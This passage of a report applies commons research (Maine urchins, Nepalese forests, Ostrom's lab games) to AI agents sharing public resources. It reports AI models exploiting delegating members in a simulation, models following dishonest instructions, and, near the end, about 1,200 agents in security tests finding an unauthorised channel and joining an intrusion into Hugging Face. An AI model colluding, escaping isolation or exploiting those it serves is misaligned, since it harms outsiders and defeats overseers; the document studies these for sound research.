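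A test of unaided skill is the closest thing to a direct measure of expertise, but it needs many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in doctors' adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 26.4 per cent, researchers would need about 7,800 examinations in each period. The Polish colonoscopy study had fewer than 800, enough to detect its 6-point fall but not a slow one. Switching off the AI to test doctors may also cause them to miss a patient's growth. The number of experts barely changes for years after firms stop hiring beginners, so a body that wants early warning would have to count entrants as well.

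Kallel and El Louadi add that unaided effort can mean hours worked without AI, decisions made without consulting it or useful public contributions, and that these measures could change differently. They also want researchers to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, because they think departures contribute most to a collapse. The knowledge-collapse model also predicts that AI advice itself eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped adding to shared knowledge. This would be strong evidence of decline, but it would appear after the other signs.

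### Whether knowledge has shrunk or moved

The fall in public questions has a rival explanation. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot see it. Counts from a single website fit both explanations equally well, but other data could distinguish between them.

| Data | If knowledge has moved | If people produce less of it |
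|---|---|---|
| The same people's posts across many public sites | Posts missing from one site turn up on others. | The total falls. |
| Company wikis, before and after staff get AI | Staff write down more of their solutions. | Staff write down the same amount or less. |
| A sample of private AI conversations | Users work through problems, test answers and correct mistakes. | Users take the first answer and leave. |

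Kallel and El Louadi suggest getting private data through partnerships with the organisations that hold it. They also propose studying firms that give AI to some teams earlier than others, using the later teams as a comparison. Researchers can use the method in the first row of the table without any company's permission, but it can detect only moves between places they can see.

They treat relocation as an alternative to a shrinking commons, but for the public the two overlap. A student cannot search a company's wiki, so the open archive stops growing either way. The distinction matters more for the remedy. A company could remove anything confidential from its staff's explanations and publish them, but only if the staff had written them down.

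AI companies hold most of the evidence for the last row, since each can see its own users' conversations and outsiders cannot. A company may also have a commercial reason to publish only the reassuring results. Yet it could provide a useful figure without releasing anyone's conversations. To keep the company from picking a flattering sample, an independent auditor would randomly select technical questions that the company's system had answered correctly, then check what share of them a person could also answer from the open web. If that share fell year after year, private answers would be replacing public ones.

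### A monitoring body that answers to users

Of all the parts of Ostrom's principles, monitoring by people who answer to the users had the strongest support. A comparison in the review by Cox and colleagues suggests that it matters who pays the monitors. Users of one forest in Nepal hired two guards with contributions from every household and supervised their work. At a second forest, the local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were beginning to take too much timber from the second forest.

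For public knowledge, the equivalent would be a body whose board represents the people who write and rely on that knowledge, such as editors, teachers, librarians and programmers. AI companies could contribute money under a fixed formula but should not be able to withdraw it after a bad report.

The body would need fixed panels, with the same sites, people and test questions every time. Suppose the trust survey went back to the same 1,000 people each year and their answers correlated at 0.8 from one year to the next. The smallest significant year-on-year change would then be about 2 points instead of 4.4. A panel doesn't remove noise from real events, such as a scandal in the week of the survey, and it needs new members as old ones drop out. The body should keep the list of sites confidential, because anyone who knew it could improve those sites and neglect the rest.

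It would also have to archive its baselines while it still can, including clean copies of pages from before 2022 and old survey questions and exam papers with their results. Each year it should add text from people who agree to write under observation, to measure how often detectors misclassify current human writing. It should also keep the old detectors and run them beside the new ones for a while, because differences between detectors could otherwise be mistaken for changes in the web.

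The body would need a legal basis or a binding contract to get company data, since a company that shares data voluntarily can stop when the figures turn bad. It would mostly need totals and audited samples rather than individual records.

It should also separate estimating how much of the web is AI-written from judging whether a particular writer used AI. A detector with known error rates can do the first, but it provides much weaker evidence for the second. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that the matter was unresolved when they wrote. Some detectors rarely flag human writing by mistake. One commercial system flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but it charges by the word, and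 Visokay and colleagues could not afford to run it on their whole sample.

Finally, the users should agree beforehand on the level at which they will act. In the earlier example, waiting for statistical significance would take about five years. Suppose archived data show a baseline of 100 with noise of 3 points, and the users agree to act when two successive annual readings average less than 95. If the index is stable, they will get a false alarm about one year in a hundred. If it is falling by 2 points a year, the chance of an alarm is at least 50 per cent by the third year and more than 80 per cent by the fourth.

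Setting the level in advance also protects it from the shifting baseline, since people who have got used to 93 may see no reason to restore 100. Because some alarms will be false, the first alarm should lead to cheap checks, such as a larger sample and an audit of company data. Costlier measures, such as a higher levy on AI use, could wait until those checks confirm the fall.

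## Absentee owners, outsiders and hired agents

A levy or a limit protects a shared resource only if it reaches the people who decide how much to take. In Törbel, those people were easy to reach because only citizens could graze the alp. Someone who sends an AI agent to a website may never visit the site or meet anyone who runs it. Commons researchers have studied similar arrangements, in which hired workers harvest a resource for a distant owner or buyers move elsewhere before the damage shows.

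### Herds with absent owners

Across much of Africa's dry rangeland, cattle owners increasingly leave the herding to others. *Herding contracts and pastoral mobility* (2015) describes a shift in livestock ownership over four decades from poor pastoralists, who live by herding, to absentee owners who pay herders. According to *Capital on the Move*, investors with little connection to livestock farming own a growing share of the herds in the West African Sahel.

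Peter Little's *Absentee herd owners and part-time pastoralists* concerns the Baringo District of northern Kenya, where there had been much debate about whether herders were mismanaging the range. Using data from 18 months in 1980 and 1981, Little suggested that some of the blame lay less with the pastoralists than with ranchers, livestock traders and townsmen who owned herds there but did not depend on them for a living.

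Absentee ownership can harm a pasture by reducing the care that goes into herding. A good herder decides every day where the animals should graze and when to move them on. Turner and Hiernaux (2008), in *Changing access to labor, pastures, and knowledge*, conclude that changes in West African livestock keeping have reduced the amount and quality of this work, with significant effects on the animals and the land. *Hired herders and herd management in Fulani Pastoralism* traces careless herding in northern Côte d'Ivoire to power struggles between owners and herders over how the work was done. Cattle damaged crops, and the resulting conflicts with farmers shut Fulani herds out of some of the best seasonal pastures, presumably including herds that were carefully managed.

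An owner who supervises his herder closely may get better care for his cattle but still leave the pasture worse off. Absentee owners in Mauritania preferred to keep their animals near their own towns, and the crowding contributed to overgrazing there.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of absentee ownership, which spread while many herding families were getting poorer and, in parts of Mali, while workers were leaving. Either change could have reduced the care that pastures received.

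### Buyers who move on

The economist Mancur Olson distinguished roving bandits from bandits who settle in one place and so have a reason to leave their victims enough to produce something next year. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to fisheries. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* explains that "roving bandits" covers market forces as well as boats from far away.

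After Japan's sea urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, buyers looked farther afield for the roe, a delicacy there, and reached Maine in 1987. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues report in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* that Maine fishers landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins that year, after recording none in the previous two years. Landings peaked at about 42 million pounds in 1993. Maine began requiring a special permit in 1992, stopped issuing new licences in 1994 and set up an advisory council of fishers and scientists in 1996. By 2009 landings had fallen to 1.45 million pounds. Where divers had cleared the urchins, kelp grew back and sheltered crabs, which kept young urchins from re-establishing themselves.

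The rules came late, which fits the argument by Berkes and colleagues that restraints have to be in place before a resource is at risk. But licensed local divers and boat crews, rather than roving harvesters, took Maine's urchins. Only the market had come from elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues think the divers overfished because each underwater ledge within the licensed area was still open access, so the next boat could take any urchins a diver left. This explanation rests largely on interviews with four fishers, a buyer and two government scientists, so it is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

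In Hardin's arithmetic, one of ten herders comes out 0.7 ahead by adding an animal, while an outsider who leaves before the grass thins gains the full 1, so both add it. Among the nearly 3,000 people licensed to take urchins in Maine in 1994, each one's share of the damage would have been close to nothing. Residents' main advantage is that they can agree on a limit and punish one another for breaking it. Lobster fishers on the same coast did develop such habits, and Johnson and colleagues note that lobster is managed at the scale at which those fishers share information.

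When buyers move on to new suppliers, their customers can also miss the damage left behind. Eriksson, Osterblom and colleagues studied Hong Kong's imports of dried sea cucumbers in *Contagious exploitation of marine resources* (2015). Between 1996 and 2011, the number of supplying countries rose from 35 to 83. Exports from the ten largest suppliers of 1996 fell from 4,481 to 2,445 tonnes, but the total stayed fairly steady because new countries made up the difference. Some of the later supply came from farms, so the figures don't measure wild stocks exactly. Neither distance from Hong Kong nor the quality of a country's government explained where the trade spread next, so a well-governed country could not assume that buyers would go elsewhere.

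### Two forests and four guards

The 2010 review takes its comparison of two Nepalese forests from Gautam and Shivakoti's *Conditions for Successful Local Collective Action in Forestry*. Each forest had two guards, both drawn from its users. The two pairs probably knew their ground and neighbours equally well, but a formal group of 264 user households hired the guards at Jyalachitti, while the municipality hired those at Dhulikhel.

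Jyalachitti's households received a yearly report on the accounts, and leading members checked the forest themselves, especially during harvests. Dhulikhel's municipality banned all harvesting. This suited the townspeople, who wanted clean water and a pleasant view. But the villagers nearby needed firewood, fodder and leaf litter, and local custom gave them the right to collect some of these. The villagers did not accept the municipality's authority and saw no reason to report one another. The guards could warn people or seize what they had cut, but neither they nor the municipality had the legal power to fine anyone.

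In 1960, Jyalachitti was open grazing land with a few scattered trees. By 2001 it had 491 trees per hectare, compared with 403 at Dhulikhel, and its trunks covered about 50% more ground. Users said that tree density had risen over the previous five years at Jyalachitti and fallen at Dhulikhel. But Dhulikhel had far more saplings and slightly more plant species, so Jyalachitti, where the guards answered to users, did not do better on every measure.

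The guards' employer was only one of several differences. Dhulikhel also had nearly 1,300 user households and a new road through the forest, but no agreed list of users and no help from the forestry office. Gautam and Shivakoti therefore cannot say how much the guards mattered. The case does show that describing guards as "accountable" is incomplete without saying to whom, since Dhulikhel's guards were accountable to a town hall whose authority many users did not recognise.

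### How an AI agent compares

The table sets out four things that can change when the taker and the sufferer are different people.

| | In the field studies | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A hired herder sees the pasture every day, but the owner who sets the terms may not. | An agent can read a site's rules in a moment. Its principal may never learn what it did there. |
| Reputation | An urchin buyer who is moving to another coast has little need of a good name in Maine. | An agent can return under a new account with no history. |
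| Exposure to loss | The buyers could go elsewhere. The divers could not, but they overfished anyway. | The agent has no livelihood to lose. Its principal loses only by relying on the same resource. |
| Ability to be sanctioned | Dhulikhel's guards could not fine anyone. Ivorian herds lost access to pasture. | A site can block an account, but that may cost the principal nothing. |

Of the four, being subject to sanctions seems to matter most. Maine's divers were exposed to the loss, and Dhulikhel's guards knew their forest, but neither was enough. If sanctions do matter most, giving an AI agent more information about a shared resource will help less than making sure its principal can be sanctioned.

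Copying makes sanctions weaker still. A village that dismisses a bad herder takes away his living, but a principal who deletes one copy of an agent loses almost nothing and can replace it at once with an identical copy. Copying does make monitoring easier in one way. Copies that run on the same model with the same instructions tend to behave alike, so a well-documented failure by one is much better evidence about the rest than one herder's behavior is about other herders.

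Software can also log every page an agent fetches and every message it sends, a far better record than any herder kept. But the log usually belongs to the principal or the AI company. Unless the people who depend on the resource can see the log, the agent is like a Dhulikhel guard, who reports only to his employer.

Finally, a principal can instruct an agent more precisely than an Ivorian cattle owner could instruct a herder he was quarrelling with. Software can easily follow a rule such as "stop when the server slows down", and one AI company could build that rule into millions of agents. But the company or the user needs a reason to give the instruction, especially when it makes the agent slower than a rival's.

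### When the threat of leaving works

Users can themselves sanction an agent that treats them badly by leaving it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models when the threat of leaving is strong enough to deter bad treatment.

In their model, a group has *m* members, one of whom, the centre, makes decisions for all the others. Running the group costs a fixed amount κ per round, split equally so that each member pays κ/*m*. In each round the centre can take an amount *d* from a member, who is locked in for *L* rounds before getting a chance to leave. The interaction continues after each round with probability δ, and α is the probability that an exploited member finds out and leaves at the first chance.

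When somebody leaves, everyone else's share of the cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of

κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

If κ is 12, the departure of one member costs the centre 2 a round in a group of three, but only about 0.13 in a group of ten. The centre compares this future cost with what it can take during the lock-in. Exploiting one member for *L* rounds is worth *d*(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ) on average. The expected cost of that member's departure is αδ^*L*/(1 − δ) times the increase above, assuming that nobody takes the empty place. The centre therefore does better to behave well only if

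*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ^*L* / (*d*(1 − δ^*L*)).

Suppose α = 0.5, κ = 12, δ = 0.9 and *d* = 1. With a lock-in of one round, the right-hand side is 54, so a group of seven meets the condition (7 × 6 = 42) but a group of eight does not (8 × 7 = 56). With a lock-in of five rounds, the right-hand side drops to about 8.6 and the limit is three members, including the centre. A longer lock-in lowers the limit because the centre can take more before anyone leaves and because the later loss is less likely to matter.

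Group size also has a lower limit. Members give up control when they delegate, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count this loss against delegating, so a group has to be large enough for the benefit of sharing costs to make up for it. If many people want to delegate and the upper limit is low, they need several centres.

### Thirty simulated agents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game with 30 agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, a language model. They chose values for which the theory allows groups of three to seven, and made detection certain, so that every exploited member left at the next opportunity. All 30 agents started under one centre in five runs and independent in another five. Each run had 20 periods of five rounds.

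All ten runs produced several groups side by side. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups were within the theoretical limits. But the groups kept growing, some to 14 members, then losing exploited members and forming again. After the first period, members were exploited in 52.9 per cent of their rounds in the runs that began with a single centre and in 42.2 per cent in the others.

Sharing costs made the agents better off in total, but the centres took most of the gain. They took 91.9 per cent of it in runs that began with independent agents. In runs that began with one centre, they took 104.4 per cent, so the other members ended up slightly worse off than if they had never delegated.

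Exploitation still occurred in groups within the theoretical size limits. Luna started to exploit additional members in 20.8 per cent of decisions in groups of three to seven and in 28 per cent in larger ones. This is most likely because the formula assumes that a lost member's place stays vacant, but in the simulation, centres could recruit replacements and members who had left could often rejoin later.

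A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, chose new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of the same 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol chose it, the reason given in most of Sol's written explanations was that departing members would soon be replaced, while Luna's explanations focused on the higher costs. These explanations may not reveal what produced the choices.

The simulation is more a test of incentives than a forecast. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own total payoff, and companies don't normally instruct an assistant that way. The runs used only five independent sets of random draws, and Sol never played a full game of its own.

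A more important limitation for the commons is that the game contained no shared resource, so the centre could exploit only its own members. The threat of leaving can protect principals from their agents, but it gives outsiders almost no protection. When an agent floods a volunteer project with reports, its user may be delighted, and the volunteers who lose their evenings to the reports can't cancel the service because they aren't its customers.

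### Providers with millions of users

Taken literally, the formula overstates the problem for a provider with a million users. It implies that one departure would raise the provider's share of a cost of 12 by about 12 trillionths, which is too little to matter. But a paying customer is worth the same subscription to a company of any size.

Suppose that each member also brings the centre a profit of *r* in every round. In a very large group, the cost-sharing term vanishes and the threat of leaving works if

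*r* ≥ *d*(1 − δ^*L*) / (αδ^*L*).

With the same values as before, *r* must be at least 0.22 when the lock-in lasts one round and 1.39 when it lasts five. The number of users no longer affects this minimum, so for a large provider, how easily people can leave probably matters more than how many there are. A user whose agent holds years of messages and preferences is locked in for longer than one who can take those records to a competitor. Free users' threat to leave is weaker than subscribers' because each free user brings in little revenue.

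Large providers also keep gaining new users, so each one who leaves is easier to replace. But a provider that exploits its users will often do it through one change that affects them all, and if the press reports it, many may leave together. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention collective departure, reputation, audits and legal penalties as ways to keep a larger group accountable. Audits look the most useful of these, since users can't leave over something they never discover.

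### Identifying, charging and limiting the owner

People outside the relationship between an agent and its owner, meaning whoever sends it, need rules that apply to the owner. Cox and colleagues quote a study that describes keeping outsiders off the fishing grounds as one of the most common ways inshore communities limit fishing. A website that wants to do something similar first has to know whose agent is visiting.

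Giving each agent a name is not enough, because the owner can make another agent. Suppose a site lets every account send three submissions a month, together worth 5 to the sender, and opening an account costs 1. Each extra account then brings a profit of 4, so the limit will not hold. It holds only if a new identity costs more than the allowance is worth, or if accounts are tied to something hard to multiply, such as a verified person or a registered company.

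Who can require agents to be labelled depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation runs alone, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet. A firm can label all its own agents, and a shared marketplace can require labels for entry. Nobody has that authority over the open internet, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things that other controls depend on but that are still missing.

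Once a community can identify the owner, it can make the owner pay for damage. An outsider who adds an animal to the ten herders' pasture might gain 1 while they lose 3. If he has to pay the full 3 whenever they catch him, the payment deters him only if they catch him more than a third of the time. If they catch him one time in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. Logs could raise the chance of detection and so allow lower penalties, which would also be less ruinous for someone whose agent made an honest mistake.

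The payment has to fall on someone who can change what the agent does, which may be the user who set the task or the AI company that built the agent. Users know what they asked for, but pursuing 10,000 of them for a few pence each would cost more than it recovered. An AI company is easier to find and could correct all its agents together, though it might respond by making them refuse harmless requests too. A reasonable division would hold users liable for what they deliberately ordered and companies for harm that sensible default settings would have prevented. Liability suits damage that somebody can trace, such as an overloaded server, but is of little use when a public archive shrinks because millions of people asked their questions in private.

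A quota for each owner removes the need to prove damage. Maine's experience suggests that identifying users without setting quotas can be too weak. By 1994 the state had a list of everyone allowed to take urchins and had closed it to newcomers. It later restricted fishing days and the size of the urchins, but it never capped the total catch or what each licence holder could take. The licences by themselves did not stop the decline, though a catch limit might also have failed, given how late the rules came and how fine-grained the resource was.

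Quotas for AI agents require a decision about who counts as one owner, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with fishing quotas. Suppose an AI company's system fetches pages for a million users. If a site counts the company as one owner, each user gets a millionth of the allowance, but if it counts every user separately, the company can take a million allowances. The site could give each user a small allowance and cap the company's total at what the server or the reviewers can handle.

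Speed is another reason to set quotas early. Anderson and colleagues (2011) found that new sea cucumber fisheries expanded five to six times faster in 1990 than in 1960, and software can spread faster than any fishing fleet. A site could start all unknown owners on a low limit and raise it for those who behave well. This would put a restraint in place before heavy use begins, as Berkes and colleagues recommend, and a mistaken limit would be easy to correct. But like GitHub's cap, the limit would not stop an owner from spreading submissions across many sites unless the sites shared their records.

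Dhulikhel shows the risk of drawing the boundary in the wrong place. Most townspeople did not regard the villagers as legal users, although the villagers said they had gathered wood there for generations. The ban made ordinary collecting an offence, but people ignored it and kept gathering wood. A website that blocks every AI agent may likewise shut out a blind reader who relies on one, or a volunteer who uses one to translate articles, and give both a reason to disguise what they are doing.

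## Communication, reciprocity and sanctions among people and AI agents

The villagers near Dhulikhel ignored a ban they had no part in making. Talking might have produced a rule they would have kept, but the two Nepalese forests differed in too many ways for a comparison to show this. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the resource the same and change only whether its users may talk to or punish one another. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested promises alone ("covenants"), penalties alone ("swords") and promises backed by penalties.

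### A game for eight players

Each of eight players receives tokens every round, 10 in some sessions and 25 in others. A token that a player keeps out of the common resource earns a fixed 5 cents, like time spent working in a factory. If the players together put *X* tokens into the resource, it returns

23*X* − 0.25*X*²

cents, which they divide in proportion to the tokens each put in. (Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, has 25 instead of 0.25, which is a misprint. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a teaching page about such experiments, has the right figure.)

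Every token in the resource gives up 5 cents elsewhere, so the group's surplus is 18*X* − 0.25*X*². It peaks at 36 tokens, where it is 324 cents. A single player with *x* tokens in the resource has a surplus of *x*(18 − 0.25*X*), and adding a little more changes it at a rate of

18 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x*

per token. The last term is the lower return on that player's own tokens. The seven others suffer the same reduction on theirs, but a selfish player ignores that and keeps adding until the expression reaches zero. If all eight do this, *X* is 8*x*, so *x* is 8 and the total is 64 tokens. The surplus is then 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the best possible. At 72 tokens it is zero.

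Without talk or fines, players with 10 tokens achieved 37 per cent of the maximum surplus, close to the prediction. Players with 25 tokens achieved −3 per cent, so they would have earned slightly more by leaving the resource alone. Few players put in the predicted 8 tokens. Players tended to put in more while returns were good, cut back after a sharp drop, and then start again. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb and found the same swings, so people can overuse this resource without calculating anything.

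### What talk and fines achieved

Ostrom reports results quite different from game theory's prediction that neither talk nor fines will help selfish players in a game with a known end. The theory predicts this because nobody can enforce a promise, and a player who pays to fine somebody bears the cost while everyone benefits.

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of maximum surplus | Broken promises |
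|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | – |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another without talking | 25 | 39%, but the cost of fining cancelled the gain | – |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | – |
| Talk and adopt their own fines | 25 | 93%, or about 90% after fines | 4% |

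Players with more tokens could gain more by cheating, which helps to explain why they broke more promises. If the eight players agree to put in 36 tokens in total, an average of 4.5 each, everyone gets a surplus of 40.5 cents. A cheat with 10 tokens does best by putting in all of them, which raises the cheat's surplus to about 76 cents and lowers everyone else's to 34. A cheat with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, which raises the cheat's surplus to 103 cents and lowers everyone else's to 23.

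After each round, players learned the group's total investment but not how much each person had invested, so they could only scold an unknown offender. Remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to get people who had broken a promise to keep it again.

Talking did more than help players work out the right number. In a related game, where players pay into a common fund, typed conversation raised contributions nearly as much as meeting face to face, but announcing possible contributions had almost no net effect. EconPort describes a version of the common-pool game in which a single conversation raised returns for only a couple of rounds, while repeated conversation kept them at 40 to 80 per cent of the maximum.

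The high score for self-chosen fines deserves some caution because only six groups had the option, and four took it. The other two reached 56 per cent of the maximum and broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time. The fines may explain only part of this difference, because members of groups that can't agree on a fine may also distrust each other.

Fieldwork supports this. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia who used local resources. People in five villages could talk. In five others, the researchers imposed the ideal limit on how much each person took, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty that the other players did not see. Villagers under this rule took more than those who could talk. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt also found that Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a laboratory game used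 nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape. Behaviour in such games therefore seems to be related to how people fish.

### What punishment costs

In the example, the cheat with 25 tokens costs each of the seven other players about 18 cents a round. Suppose a player has to pay 20 cents to fine the cheat. If the fine works, that player recovers the money in two rounds, but the other six save the same amount each round without paying, so each player has a reason to wait for someone else to impose the fine.

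Players in the experiments often paid to fine one another, especially when fining was cheap and the fine was large. If all seven players in the example pay, they spend 140 cents to stop a loss of 124 cents a round, and the fines themselves destroy more money. These losses could cancel out the gains from punishment.

Punishment can also start feuds. Ostrom describes "blind revenge", in which fined players apparently retaliated against people who took little from the resource, suspecting them of imposing the fine. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let players in a common-fund game respond to punishment with punishment. They retaliated about a quarter of the time, which made people less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran common-fund games with punishment in 16 cities and found that people in some cities also heavily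 punished generous contributors.

*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a version by Marco Janssen and colleagues that was closer to a real pasture. Players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, which grew back only near remaining tokens. They again paid to punish each other, but punishment increased the harvest only when players could also talk. The magazine *Reason* calculated that talk alone raised harvests by 66 per cent, but this exaggerates the gain because the baseline is the lowest result from games without talk or punishment.

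The difference probably arises because players can't tell from a fine alone why they were fined. A player who loses tokens may have taken too much, or may be the target of someone's revenge. Once the group has agreed on a limit, players can easily understand a fine as a penalty for exceeding it.

### Acting through a machine

All of these people made their own choices. People can become more or less cooperative when they instruct a machine to choose for them.

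Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) gave participants a choice between their own comfort in a car and a shared environmental benefit. People who programmed an autonomous car in advance chose the shared benefit more often than people who decided as they drove. The researchers attribute this to the immediate reward being less vivid during programming. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used a game in which a group has to collect enough money to avoid a probable loss. Groups succeeded more often when their members delegated to artificial agents, although participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people. An agent with fixed instructions keeps following them where a person might give in to temptation partway through or stop contributing after feeling betrayed.

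Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that people were less honest when they delegated a task to a machine. They paid participants according to the number reported for a die roll. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the roll themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it. Fewer than one in five chose honesty when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Human agents refused blatantly dishonest instructions much more often than the language models of the time did.

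The form of the instruction may account for much of the difference, because a person who asks for profit can benefit from cheating without asking for it, while a person who writes a rule has to decide exactly what the machine will do. In the common-pool game, somebody who writes "put in 4 tokens" has to decide whether to hold back, while "maximise my earnings" leads a capable agent to put in about 20 if the others keep to the agreement. People usually give AI assistants goals, because spelling out every step would defeat the purpose. But no group suffered from the lie in the die-roll experiments, so they don't show how much people would use a goal to avoid asking for cheating outright when their neighbours bear the loss.

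### When language models share a resource

GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of language models in a commons. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90, 70 and 30 tonnes over the next three months, and then the lake is empty.

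In simulations where AI agents shared a resource, most models of the time used it up, and the best one sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents overused the resource more when they could not talk to each other, and less when each was prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Those models are now obsolete, and many of their failures came from poor foresight.

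Newer models still have trouble when each serves a different user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two arrangements in four settings: teams in which each user has their own agent, and a single coordinator that serves everyone. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In one case they want 288 million tokens (units of text that a model processes) and have 100 million. The score is the value of the finished work as a share of the highest value possible.

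| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Talk therefore helps agents a great deal, as it does people. But many agents did too little, which was not the problem in the eight-player game. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. With one of OpenAI's models, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Larger teams also lost value by using tokens on jobs they never finished.

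The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the teams. In the eight-player game, everyone gains from an agreement on 36 tokens. Here the best plan may leave one user's job undone because another's is more valuable. The coordinator can accept that, but an agent that does so lets down its own user. Loyalty may therefore explain part of the gap between 64 and 30 per cent, but it cannot explain why so many agents never acted for anyone.

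Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. Teams with a lead did better at every size, even when the lead could only advise. Teams whose lead was told to rank jobs by value outperformed the single coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. This suggests that the agents had lacked someone to turn their messages into a decision, and that punishment was unnecessary once they had a lead.

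Agents did not always need a lead. In a second setting, four agents each wanted to get their users' code into a release before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time to include all of it. Teams delivered about 80 per cent of the possible value, compared with 92 or 93 per cent for the coordinator. When Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they achieved about 97 per cent without a lead. The other teams seem to have mainly lacked agreement on whose work should come first.

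### When messages do not help

In the clinic setting, each caller's agent tries to fit an urgent patient into a full calendar, which means rebooking a patient who has a routine appointment. For four of the five models, teams that could not message did at least as well as teams that could. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time without messaging and 69.5 per cent with it in the same episodes.

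The silent agents could still follow each other's work through the shared calendar and patients' notes. Commons users have long coordinated in this way. The irrigators in the Peruvian case, for example, learned what their neighbours were doing by looking at the channel. When a shared record already contains what everyone needs, messages may mostly add to the reading.

Better information often would not have helped. In 80 per cent of the cases where patients' details arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents tended to offer the urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine patient. The team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3, when the agents were instructed to book the urgent patient the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking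 before ending the call.

The fourth setting shows that a message from one agent to another can have no effect. Personal assistants placed a group order or made a group booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94 per cent of cases, the request was sent to the agent that would finalise the order, but it reached that agent's working text in time in only 47 to 67 per cent. When it did, the final order honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it did not.

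Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases that Opus 5's teams had failed. A plain rerun succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 per cent, while reserving the final step for a lead made almost no difference. People in the laboratory needed no such rule because they had to finish talking before they went back to their terminals. Software agents can talk and act at the same time, so the system has to make them read their messages before they act.

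Even agents that know the same facts can get in each other's way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents a choice between two servers. At the last decision in one test, nine jobs remained, and one server could complete six jobs and the other two. If *m* agents choose the first server and *b* the second, they complete

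min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

jobs. Seven agents on the first and two on the second would complete eight. But once the agents learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure, all nine copies of one model chose it, completed six jobs and left the other server idle. An agent that went to the smaller server instead would have been certain to succeed.

Talk may not solve this if nine copies respond to every message in the same way. Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions about how to use it, spread demand better in two models. Random choice would also help. If each agent chose the larger server with probability 7/9, the group would complete about 7.4 jobs on average. People's choices already vary because they have different habits and make different guesses about what others will do.

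### How cheating and collusion can spread

Most people who cooperate in a commons do so only if others do too, and they can stop when they see others cheat. An AI agent that sees a teammate's cheating accepted might likewise treat cheating as allowed.

Ostrom thought that a small fine reassures everyone else that cheaters get caught. Among AI agents, however, a rejected attempt to cheat could also show the others a shortcut they had not considered, so rejecting it might not be enough to stop cheating from spreading. If so, a community of agents might do better to keep the details of an offence private, though human communities often publicise them.

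Communication can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026 that were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A price-fixing cartel also depends on promises and trust among its members. Communication that helps a group therefore benefits the public only when the group's interests match the public's.

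### Promises, reputation, shame and the cost of punishing

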